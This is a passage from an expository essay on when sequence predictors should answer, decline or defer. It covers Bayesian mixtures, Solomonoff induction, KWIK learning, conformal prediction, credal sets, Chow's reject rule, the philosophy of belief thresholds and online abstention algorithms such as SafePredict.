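| Circle count | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of five | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The majority system predicts more often whichever rule is true, but it makes one wrong prediction if the true rule is either of the first two in the table. For example, four of the five rules give 8 as the fourth term, so the system predicts 8 even when the lazy caterer rule is true and the correct term is 7. The system therefore no longer guarantees that its predictions are correct when the true rule is in the set.

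A majority also depends on how many versions of a rule the designer included. For the seventh term, the circle count and the sum of five have one vote each. Adding twenty variants of the sum of five that differ from it only much later would give 61 a majority of 21 to 1 without adding any evidence for it. Under the unanimity rule, these variants would make no difference here, because the two original rules already disagree about the seventh term.

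With the hundred exception rules, a system that requires a 90% majority can stop predicting after a long run of correct predictions. Suppose the circle count is true. Before the eighth term, 100 of the 101 surviving rules give 99, so the system predicts 99. The exception rules then fail one by one, and the majority shrinks. Before the 100th term, only nine rules are left and eight of them agree, which is less than 90%. The system therefore makes no prediction for the next eight terms, even though the circle count has been right 99 times in a row. Giving each exception rule a very small weight from the start would prevent this, but the designer then has to decide how probable each rule is.

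## How declining differs from giving probabilities

A system that gives every rule a weight can say something useful even when the rules disagree. It reports how much weight stands behind each candidate for the next term, and this report is a forecast. The standard method is a *Bayesian mixture*:

1. Before seeing any terms, give each rule a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. These starting weights are the *prior*.
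2. After each term, delete the rules that gave something else.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. For each possible next term, add up the weights of the rules that give it. The sum is that term's probability.

Of the five rules used earlier (doubling, the circle count, the sum of five, the cake numbers and the lazy caterer numbers), only the first three fit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Doubling gives 32 as the next term, and the other two give 31. If all five rules start with equal weights, 31 has a probability of 2/3 and 32 has 1/3. A designer who thinks doubling is much more common might give it a starting weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. The weights of the three remaining rules then add up to 0.9, so 32 has a probability of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The unanimity rule returns ⊥ under both priors because it does not use weights.

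### The cost of a forecast

A forecast that gives 31 a probability of 2/3 is neither right nor wrong when the next term turns out to be 31, so counting mistakes can't measure its error. A common measure is *log loss*, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual term. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and infinite for 0. If the circle count is the true rule, the loss on each of the first three terms is zero, since all five rules agree on them.

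| Actual term | Equal weights: probability | Cost in bits | 0.8 on doubling: probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 57 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All terms together | 1/5 | 2.32 | 1/20 | 4.32 |

The bottom row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the log losses. The products, 1/5 and 1/20, equal the circle count's starting weights because the probability that a mixture gives to a whole list is the total starting weight of the rules that fit it, and only the circle count fits this one. Once the true rule is the only one left, the total log loss is −log₂ of its starting weight, and later terms add nothing. With equal weights, the total is 2.32 bits whichever of the five rules is true, whereas the number of ⊥s under the unanimity rule depends on which one is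 true. Giving doubling a starting weight of 0.8 lowers the total to 0.32 bits if doubling is true and raises it to 4.32 bits if any other rule is.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves more generally that, on any sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member by at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. The members can be exact rules or *chance models*, which themselves give probabilities, such as a model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

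The result doesn't help if every member fails. When the points on the circle are evenly spaced, the sixth term is 30, and both priors above give it a probability of 0. The log loss is infinite, and step 3 then divides by zero. At this point, a system following the unanimity rule reports that no rule fits. A forecaster can avoid the division by zero by including a chance model that draws each term at random. Suppose this model draws from the numbers 0 to 99 and starts with a weight of 0.1, which leaves 0.18 for each of the five rules. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the mixture gives 30 a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion, for a log loss of about 42 bits. Once 30 appears, the mixture gives every number from 0 to 99 a probability of 1% for each later term. Someone who knows how the forecaster works can read this as "no rule fits", but others may see only a very vague forecast.

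### Solomonoff's universal forecaster

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to mix all the rules that a computer can follow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains the idea at length. One way to describe it is to imagine a general-purpose computer that runs an endless string of coin flips as its program. Some such programs produce output that begins with the terms seen so far. The probability that Solomonoff's method gives to a candidate next term is the share of those programs, weighted by probability, whose output continues with that term. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

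The main guarantee concerns the probability that the forecaster gives to wrong terms. Write M for its probability of the correct next term. If a program generates the sequence, then adding up 1 − M over all terms, for ever, gives at most

K · ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 69. Since an endless sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers shrink towards zero, the forecasts must approach certainty about the correct terms. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same result loosely as a number of mistakes of the order of the sequence's complexity.

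The small mixture has the same kind of limit, with −ln of the true rule's starting weight instead of K · ln 2. For five equal weights, the limit is ln 5, or about 1.61. If the circle count is the true rule, the wrong terms receive a total of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.28.

The limit on total error does not show when the errors come. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a sequence that repeats a single image that takes about a million bits to describe. The limit is very large, but almost all of it applies to the first copy. After that, a short program can copy the image again, so the limit on future errors is small. If the sequence later switches to something new and complicated, the limit on future errors is large because it also covers errors after the switch.

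The forecast is never completely certain, however. After n terms that are all 1, programs that print n 1s and then a 0 still have some weight. The probability of a 0 is roughly 2^−k, where k is the number of bits needed to describe n, so it is higher after 1,000,000 terms than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. With such programs in the set, the unanimity rule would never name a term. Solomonoff's forecaster always gives a forecast, but it needs the weights to keep all those programs from outweighing the simple ones.

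No computer can run Solomonoff's forecaster exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every forecasting program fails on some sequence a computer can generate. Given any program that forecasts sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next term to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence by running the forecasting program at each step, but the program loses at least one bit on every term and never learns the pattern. A program can approximate Solomonoff's forecasts, but *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can do as well on average and still do much worse on individual tasks, so a good average is of little use to somebody who wants to extend one particular sequence.

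### Chance and ignorance

In the five-rule example, each rule fixes the sixth term, so the 2/3 probability for 31 reflects only the system's ignorance of which rule is true. Continuing the circle count gives 31 as the sixth term every time. By contrast, a forecast of 1/2 for heads on a fair coin reflects chance, and learning more about the coin does not improve it.

A single probability does not show whether it is based on evidence or on a lack of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a fair coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. It is natural to give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but there is plenty of evidence for this number with the first coin, while with the second there is just no reason to favour heads over tails.

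A KWIK learner, which must answer accurately or return ⊥, treats the two coins differently. Here the question is not whether the next toss will be heads, but what the probability of heads is. If the learner already knows that the coin is fair, it answers 0.5 at once. For an untested coin it returns ⊥, sees one toss, returns ⊥ again, and so on, until the share of heads is a reliable estimate. Li and colleagues work out how long this takes. By a standard inequality, the chance that the share of heads in T tosses differs from the true probability by more than ε is at most

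2e^(−2Tε²).

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the user will accept, and solving for T gives

T = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40, or about 184.4, so the learner returns ⊥ 185 times. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738. If the learner saw the coin's probability after a ⊥ instead of one toss, a single ⊥ would be enough.

If 97 of the 185 tosses come up heads, the learner stops declining and answers 0.52, because it can now estimate the probability of heads to within 0.1. The next toss is still about as hard to predict as the first, so a predictor that had to name the outcome would have gained almost nothing from the 185 tosses.

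Bayesians can also tell the coins apart by looking at more than one forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on every possible bias of the untested coin. After one head, the forecaster's probability of another head rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while for the known fair coin it stays at 1/2. The forecaster therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3 for the untested coin and 1/4 for the fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but adds that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin. For a single toss, both bets have the same expected value.

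### A forecaster that can decline

The two approaches can be combined. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, turn a Bayesian mixture into a KWIK learner. It starts with K models, which can be exact rules or chance models, and gives them equal weights. At each step it does the following:

1. It drops any model that has given the terms so far less than δ times the probability that the mixture gave them.
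2. It measures how far each remaining model's forecast for the next term is from the mixture's.
3. If the largest distance is at most ε, it gives the mixture's forecast. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

If the true model is among the K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every forecast the learner gives is within ε of the true probability. The number of ⊥s is at most a constant times (K/ε) · ln(K/δ). For a fair coin, such a learner can eventually forecast 1/2 confidently.

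Lattimore and colleagues' learner follows the unanimity rule when the rules it considers are exact. They measure distance on a scale from 0, for identical forecasts, to 2, for forecasts with nothing in common. A rule is at a distance of 2 − 2√p from the mixture, where p is the mixture's probability for the term that the rule gives. When surviving rules disagree, at least one of their terms has a probability of 1/2 or less, so the rule behind it is at a distance of at least 0.58. For any ε below that, one dissenting rule is therefore enough to make the learner output ⊥. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, for example, doubling is at a distance of 0.85. The weights don't affect when the learner answers, because exact rules either agree about the next term or contradict each other.

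### Lists of candidates

A system can give more information than ⊥ without using weights by listing the terms predicted by its surviving rules, such as 31 and 32 after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In the realizable case, this list always contains the correct term. The list is most useful when the disagreement is narrow. If a far-fetched exception rule blocks the answer 99, the list "99 or 100" may be enough for the user.

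A list of possible next terms is sometimes no more informative than declining. If the rule can be any recurrence that uses the previous five terms, for example, any number can follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31. A shorter list would leave out terms given by some rule that fits, so it would sometimes be wrong.

*Conformal prediction* is a method for making such lists with a known error rate. It uses past cases with known answers to decide how long the list must be. Suppose a system has made forecasts for 99 earlier sequences and has since learned their next terms. To get lists that contain the correct term 90% of the time:

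1. For each past sequence, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to the correct term.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. (In general, for n past cases, it is number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.)
3. For a new sequence, list every candidate whose score is no higher than this.

If the 90th score is 0.7, the list contains every term with a probability of at least 0.3. With equal weights on the five rules, the list contains both 31 and 32. If the 90th score is 0.5, it contains only 31.

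The guarantee holds even if the prior is poor, since a poor prior leads to high scores and therefore longer lists. But it requires that the new sequence come from the same source as the old ones, as if someone had shuffled all 100 together and picked one to be new. School puzzles are a poor guide to how long the lists should be for counts from physics. The 90% is also an average over sequences, so it doesn't mean that this particular list has a 90% chance of being right. Lists for hard sequences may fail much more often than lists for easy ones. The successive terms of a single sequence can't serve as the past cases without further argument, because their order matters.

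### Sets of probabilities

If no single prior is justified, a system can use many and report the range of forecasts. Suppose the designer assumes only that each of the five rules has a starting weight of at least 0.05. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the probability of 32 is between 6% and 89%. The low end comes from priors that give doubling 0.05 and put as much weight as possible on the circle count and the sum of five. The high end comes from the prior that gives doubling 0.8. After 57, only the circle count is left, so all these priors give 99 a probability of 100%. The range shrinks to a single certain forecast exactly when the unanimity rule gives an answer.

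Specialists call such a set of probabilities a *credal set*. Unlike a single probability, it separates chance from ignorance. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that each probability in the set represents randomness, and the extent of the set represents what the forecaster doesn't know. The tested coin gets the single value 0.5, while the untested coin can get the whole range from 0 to 1. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) mentions methods that use conformal prediction to build credal sets with guarantees that hold for a limited amount of data.

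A set of priors that is too wide can make learning impossible. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and a forecaster allows every prior over these two possibilities. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the evidence for 60% is overwhelming. But for any final probability, some allowed prior is extreme enough to produce it, so the probability of the 60% coin still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Requiring a weight of at least 0.05 on each possibility removes the problem in this example, because the 60% coin then ends up with a probability close to 1 under every allowed prior. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of such sets avoids belief inertia. Inertia is less of a problem for exact rules, because one wrong term eliminates a rule under every prior.

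New information can also widen the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White about a statement X that the forecaster knows nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" showing. Before the toss, the forecaster's probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin shows heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads is anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. White considers this absurd, since seeing "X" hardly seems to be evidence about the coin. Defenders of such ranges reply that each prior in the set is updated correctly, and that the evidence supports different conclusions under different priors.

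### The difficulty of scoring a range

Forecasters minimize their expected log loss only by reporting the probabilities they believe. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*. For example, if a forecaster thinks the next term is 31 with probability 2/3 and 32 with probability 1/3, reporting those numbers gives an expected loss of 0.92 bits, while reporting 0.9 for 31 and 0.1 for 32 raises it to 1.21 bits.

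Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper score exists for forecasts given as sets, if the score depends only on the report and the outcome. The widest report, "anything from 0 to 1", shows why. If a score never rewards dishonesty, then for a forecaster who has no idea, this report must do at least as well as any other, whatever the true probability is. But then a forecaster who knows that the probability is 2/3 can't expect to gain by saying so, because the vague report does just as well. Singh and colleagues show that a score avoids rewarding dishonesty only if it is the same for every report, in which case it doesn't reward honesty either.

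Their solution brings in the person who will use the forecast. This user has to turn the set of probabilities into a decision, for instance by taking a weighted average. The user tells the forecaster in advance how likely each choice of weights is, but picks the weights at random only after receiving the report. The user then acts on the resulting average, and the forecaster gets a share of the user's gains. Since any weights may come up, the forecaster does best by reporting the whole set accurately. This works for a forecaster with a client, but it is less convenient for comparing two programs on a list of sequences, where nobody is making a decision.

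### What silence leaves out

A Bayesian can object that declining discards information. If the circle count and a hundred exception rules are all weighted equally, the mixture gives 99 a probability of about 99% for the eighth term, while the unanimity rule returns ⊥. A user who has to act anyway would be better off with the forecast. The user can later turn the forecast into an answer or a ⊥ by setting a minimum probability that reflects how bad a mistake would be, but can't recover a forecast from a ⊥.

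Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes a related argument against ranges of probabilities, using two bets. Applied to the sixth term, with 31 and 32 as the only candidates, they are:

- Bet A loses $10 if the term is 32 and wins $15 if it is 31.
- Bet B wins $15 if the term is 32 and loses $10 if it is 31.

The user hears about both bets in advance and then decides on them one after the other. Taking both brings in $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is a mistake. A user with a single probability p for 32 never makes this mistake, because bet A has a positive expected value if p is below 60% and bet B does if p is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. A user whose probability is a range from 6% to 89% could refuse both, because each bet is favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others, which makes it seem reasonable to refuse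 each one. Elga considers having this user bet according to the midpoint of the range, but objects that evidence too thin to support one exact probability is also too thin to support one exact price for a bet.

Other philosophers have found rules for betting with ranges that forbid refusing both bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Some defenders of ranges hold that refusing both can be reasonable. The argument is much weaker against a system that returns ⊥ together with its list of candidates, because a user needs to know only that the term is 31 or 32 to see that the two bets together are safe. A user given only ⊥ would not know this and would miss the $5.

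### What a single number hides

The argument for declining is that the probabilities depend heavily on the designer's opinion of the rules, set as weights before the first term. The five terms fit doubling and the circle count equally well, but someone who reads "32, with a probability of 89%" may well think that they point strongly to doubling. Doubling started with 16 times the circle count's weight, 0.8 against 0.05, and still has 16 times as much after the fifth term. Its probability rose from 80% to 89% only because the terms eliminated two other rules. With equal starting weights, the same terms would give doubling a probability of 33%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) objects more generally that committing to a single estimate means treating it as the truth and ignoring the learner's uncertainty about it.

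Equal weights are not a neutral choice either. Equal weights for the three surviving rules give 31 a probability of 2/3, but equal weights for the two candidate terms give it 1/2. Bradley argues that a reasonable degree of belief shouldn't depend on such differences in presentation, and that sets of probabilities meet this requirement better than single probabilities. Solomonoff's weights have a similar problem, since they depend on the choice of computer. Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, two choices of computer can give probabilities that differ by any factor.

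Bayesians can fairly reply that the unanimity rule also depends on the designer's opinions, because leaving a rule out of the set amounts to giving it zero weight. The unanimity rule does avoid the further choice of how to weigh the remaining rules. But a forecaster can be open about that choice by publishing the prior or giving the forecast under several priors. "32 has a probability of 33% with equal weights and 89% if the doubling rule starts with a weight of 80%" is a good output, and it shows that the terms alone do not determine the answer.

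Sometimes there is evidence for the weights. If a publisher's answer key covers a thousand puzzles that begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the next term is 32 in 890 of them, 89% is a measured frequency, and giving a forecast for the publisher's next such puzzle is more useful than answering ⊥.

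## Weighing silence against a wrong answer

After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the mixture with equal weights gives 31 a probability of 2/3. Whether that is high enough to name 31 depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct term earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and silence earns nothing. The number λ is the *error penalty*. If the most probable term has probability p, naming it earns on average

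p − λ(1 − p).

This is more than 0, the score for silence, exactly when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Answer only above | Average score for naming 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.33 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.33 |
| 99 | 99% | −32.33 |

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer 31, and with a penalty of 3 it should stay silent. The top row shows the scoring of a five-option multiple-choice exam that deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Its threshold of 20% equals the chance that a blind guess is right. Some tests of language models also deduct points for wrong answers.

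An answer is worth giving as long as the penalty λ is below p/(1 − p), the odds that the answer is right, so no finite penalty makes certainty necessary. For 31, the odds are 2 to 1. When the circle count and a hundred exception rules each have the same weight, the odds on 99 as the eighth term are 100 to 1. The unanimity rule returns ⊥ there, which suits only a user for whom one wrong term is worse than a hundred correct ones are good. As λ grows without limit, the probability required for an answer approaches 100%, and in the limit the system answers only when every rule with a positive weight gives the same term.

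The formula takes the probability as given, so any fault in the weights affects its result. With a penalty of 3, a system with equal starting weights stays silent after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If the designer instead gives doubling a starting weight of 0.8, the probability of 32 is 89% and the system answers 32.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow published this kind of threshold in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. Chow's rule, as usually stated, assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer, and c to a refusal, or "rejection". The machine should answer only if its best answer has a probability above 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) turns this into the formula above, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 1/4.

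The rule also gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals. Suppose a system answers one case where it has a 60% chance of being right and declines another where it has a 70% chance. If it swapped the two, it would decline just as often and make fewer errors on average. No such swap would help a system that always declines the answers least likely to be right.

Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues (2017), in *SafePredict*, point out that estimating probabilities from complex data can be harder than choosing an answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying Chow's rule doesn't require knowing the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it lies on. If c = 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

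This helps with the five-rule system if the designer assumes only that each rule has a starting weight of at least 0.05. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the probability of 32 can reach 89%, and that of 31 can reach 94%. With a penalty of 19, the threshold is 95%, so every allowed set of weights leads to silence and the designer doesn't have to choose one. With a penalty of 3, some sets lead to answering 31, some to answering 32, and some to silence.

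### Seeking truth and avoiding error

Philosophers had argued over this trade-off long before Chow. W. K. Clifford wrote in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are two different laws. Someone who believes nothing obeys the second perfectly but gains no truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He argued that leaving a question open is itself a decision, and that it also risks losing the truth. He thought that how people weigh the two laws depends on their "passional nature".

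Some recent philosophers have turned the two laws into a score. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives a true belief R points, takes W points away for a false one, and gives nothing for not believing. Believing a claim then has a positive expected score if its probability is above

W/(R + W),

which is the threshold above with λ = W/R. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold and describes a belief as a bet that pays if the claim is true and costs something if it is false.

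When each belief is scored separately, the beliefs with the highest expected score can be ones that can't all be true. For example, Easwaran's title character believes every claim in a book she has written, but she also believes that the book contains at least one mistake, because every earlier book on the subject did.

The same thing happens when a system has to give many terms at once. Suppose the circle count and the hundred exception rules have equal weights, and the system is asked for the 8th to the 107th terms in advance. At each position, the circle count's value is correct with probability 100/101. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong term, the system should name all hundred values. At most one will be wrong, so it earns at least 90 points. But the whole list has only a 1 in 101 chance of being correct. If a single wrong term would ruin the list for the user, the system should treat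 the list as one answer and withhold it.

Isaac Levi's theory also allows partial silence. As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, explains it, the inquirer can accept one candidate, or only that the truth is among several. Each possible answer A has the value

Q(A) − q·M(A).

Here Q(A) is the probability of A, and M(A) is larger the less A rules out. With three equally informative candidates, M is 1/3 for naming one, 2/3 for leaving two open and 1 for leaving all three open. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures the inquirer's boldness. Rejecting a candidate loses its probability but gains q times its share of M, so the inquirer should reject every candidate whose probability is below that product.

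In Olsson's example, a liquid has a 90% chance of turning red, a 9% chance of turning white and a 1% chance of turning blue. If q = 0.3, the cut-off is 10%, and the inquirer concludes that the liquid will be red. If q = 0.2, the cut-off is about 6.7%, so the more cautious inquirer concludes only that it will be red or white. For the sixth term of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, with 31 and 32 as the only candidates, M is 1/2 for each. A system that weights its rules equally would name 31 if q is above 2/3, and otherwise report "31 or 32".

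### Are the weights arbitrary?

Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to believe a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example, based on a point by Thomas Kelly, in which a claim has a probability of 65%. Someone with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of 67% and suspends judgment, while someone with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 60% and believes the claim. The evidence doesn't favour either pair of numbers. Likewise, a predictor could output ⊥ only because its designer was timid about wrong answers.

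Dorst answers that the purpose of the question determines the weights. If three horses have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, people readily say they think the first will win. If they are told that a new particle exists with a probability of 90%, they may still want more data before saying they think it exists. The question about the horses calls for little more than a best guess, so a mistake counts for less.

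Dorst also argues that a mistake should normally count for more than a success. Otherwise a person could guarantee a net gain by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. That argument doesn't apply to a predictor that can name only one term, so a penalty below 1 can be reasonable when the user just wants a best guess.

Practical consequences can also set the weights. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept hypotheses, because no evidence is conclusive and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, discusses the example of the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. Levi objected that a scientist can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim in mind. Audi agrees that whether a hypothesis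 is scientifically acceptable is a separate question from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist might accept that the drug is safe and still oppose its general use until there is more evidence.

A sequence predictor can separate the two questions by printing "31, at odds of 2 to 1" and leaving the penalty to the user, who knows how much harm a mistake would do. Rudner objected to a similar proposal, that scientists should report only how probable a hypothesis is, by arguing that stating the probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it. The objection partly applies here, since the odds of 2 to 1 depend on the designer's decision to weight the rules equally, but it doesn't make the user's penalty arbitrary. If the predictor itself has to choose between a term and ⊥, its designer should state the penalty and the use it was chosen for, because a penalty that suits a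 puzzle page may be far too low for a drug dose.

### What happens after ⊥

Silence scores 0 in the formula, but it usually does some harm. Somebody may have to wait, a person may have to do the work, or other software may carry out a default action. James thought that waiting usually does little harm in science, where the facts stay as they are and few questions are urgent. Law courts, however, have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. The harm can also differ from one case to the next, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. A user who can wait for the sixth term loses little by getting ⊥, but one who has to prepare for it in advance may lose a lot.

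If silence costs k points, the system should answer when

p > (λ − k)/(1 + λ).

Once k is larger than λ, any answer is better than none.

Suppose a battery-powered receiver has picked up radio pulses at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a predictor has to set the minute when it turns on for the next one. A recorded pulse is worth $100. If the receiver turns on at the wrong minute, it misses the pulse and a technician has to reset it, for a loss of $300. If the predictor returns ⊥, the control software leaves the receiver on until the pulse arrives. This records the pulse but drains the battery, which costs $250 to replace, for a net loss of $150.

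In units of $100, λ is 3 and k is 1.5, so the threshold for answering is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. If silence were free, it would be 75%. With a probability of 2/3 for minute 31, answering loses about $33 on average and returning ⊥ loses $150, so answering is better, even though it has a one in three chance of the worst outcome.

A better default would remove most of the problem. If the predictor returned ⊥ together with the candidates 31 and 32, the control software could wake the receiver for both minutes. That would use little more power than waking it for one, and it would catch the pulse provided the true rule is in the set. A designer who finds that silence causes too much harm should look at how the rest of the system handles ⊥ before lowering the threshold.

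### Asking a person

Some AI safety researchers want systems to hand uncertain cases to a human. *Reliable prediction*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical system that is powerful but not especially reliable and predicts how a human would answer yes-or-no questions. The system should give its prediction when that prediction is reliable, and otherwise output ⊥, ask the human, and learn from the answer. The proposal is meant for settings where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic, which corresponds to a very large λ.

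The article suggests KWIK learning as one way to do this. In its example, 100 prediction programs, called experts, take the place of the rules, and the system asks the human whenever the predictions of the experts that have done well so far differ by more than a small margin.

Researchers have found it hard to prove such guarantees except in simple cases, such as a short list of experts or predictors that are all linear. The article also discusses *active learning*, in which the system chooses which questions to ask. A system that asks about the cases it finds most ambiguous may ask "weird" questions whose answers teach it little. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, as the circle count and the sum of five do about the sixth term for evenly spaced points. A system with only those two rules detects no ambiguity there, so it doesn't ask about that term.

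Referral also takes someone's time, and the person may be wrong. Suppose the person is right with probability r and each referral costs h points. Referring a case earns r − λ(1 − r) − h on average, so the system does better to answer by itself if

p > r − h/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 3, a deduction of 0.4 for referring and a person who is right 95% of the time, this threshold is 85%. Referring the sixth term then gains 0.4 points on average, while answering 31 loses 0.33. If the person is right only 70% of the time, referring loses 0.6 points on average, so leaving the question unanswered is better.

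The relevant r is the person's accuracy on the cases that the system refers, which may be much lower than their accuracy in general. A person who sees only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has no more information than the system and will probably say 32, whereas one who knows that the numbers count regions of a circle can work out the answer. Referral is therefore most useful when the person has information that the system lacks.

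People can also check a limited number of cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit how often a system may decline, so nobody has to specify how bad each error is. If a person can check 20 cases a day, for example, the system could refer the 20 in which its best answer has the lowest probability.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

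Some decision rules use no probabilities. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) discusses three of them as ways to express an attitude to risk. *Minimax* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the rules that fit the sequence disagree, any term the system names might lose λ points, while silence scores 0, so minimax chooses silence. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Silence can fall short by 1 point and a wrong term by 1 + λ, so this rule also chooses silence, however small the penalty.

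The *Hurwicz criterion* gives the best outcome a weight α and the worst a weight 1 − α. Naming a term then has the value α − λ(1 − α), and the system should answer if α > λ/(1 + λ). This is the earlier threshold with the user's optimism in place of the probability. But the criterion can't distinguish 31 from 32, because both have the same best and worst outcomes. It also gives the same result whether one rule in a hundred disagrees with the rest or the rules split evenly.

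Another approach compares the system's total loss over many terms with that of the best expert in hindsight. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, study sequences of 0s and 1s, where a wrong prediction adds a loss of 1 and silence adds a loss of c, which is less than 1/2. Their system lowers an expert's weight after each mistake but never removes the expert, so no expert has to be perfect. If the prediction with more weight has a share s of the total, the system stays silent with probability 2(1 − s) and otherwise gives that prediction. It therefore always answers when the experts are unanimous, stays silent two times out of three when the share is 2/3, and never answers when the weight is evenly split.

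For N experts, the system's expected total cost exceeds that of the best expert by at most

ln N / (2(1 − 2c)),

however long the sequence is and whatever produces it. With five experts and c = 1/4, this is about 1.6. If the system had to predict every term, the corresponding limit would be about 28 after 1,000 terms and 284 after 100,000. The option of silence therefore makes a large difference even though silence isn't free. But the guarantee is only relative. If the best expert is wrong a third of the time, the system may do about as badly.

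A user may care more about the share of answers that are wrong. Kocak and colleagues designed SafePredict to limit that share. The user sets a target error rate ε, such as 10%, and SafePredict selects which predictions from an existing program, the base predictor, to give the user and which to withhold. It makes no assumptions about the data or how the base predictor works.

SafePredict treats the choice as a contest between two experts. One is the base predictor, and the other is a "dummy" that always declines and pays a fixed charge of ε each time. For every term:

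1. SafePredict passes on the prediction with a probability equal to the base predictor's current weight, and otherwise declines.
2. When the true term arrives, it multiplies the base predictor's weight by e^(−η) if the prediction was wrong and leaves it unchanged if it was right. The number η sets how fast the weights change.
3. It multiplies the dummy's weight by e^(−ηε) and rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1.

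With a target error rate of 10%, nine correct predictions cancel one wrong one. The threshold formula gives the same ratio when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, so the system should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. SafePredict also counts the predictions it withheld, so a base predictor that improves can regain its weight.

Kocak and colleagues prove that, for any target below 50%, the error rate on answered cases eventually falls to the target or below if the number of answers keeps growing. If the base predictor's long-run error rate is already below the target, SafePredict declines only finitely many times. If it is well above the target, SafePredict eventually declines almost always. A long period of frequent errors can make SafePredict keep declining long after the base predictor has recovered, so one version moves a little of the dummy's weight back to the base predictor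 at every step.

The proved limit on the expected error rate approaches the target slowly. With a target of 10%, equal starting weights and the best choice of η, the limit is about 25% after 100 answers and 11.5% after 10,000. The best η isn't known in advance, and the practical method of setting it makes the allowed excess over 10% about 3.4 times as large. The limit is little help to someone with a single list of five terms.

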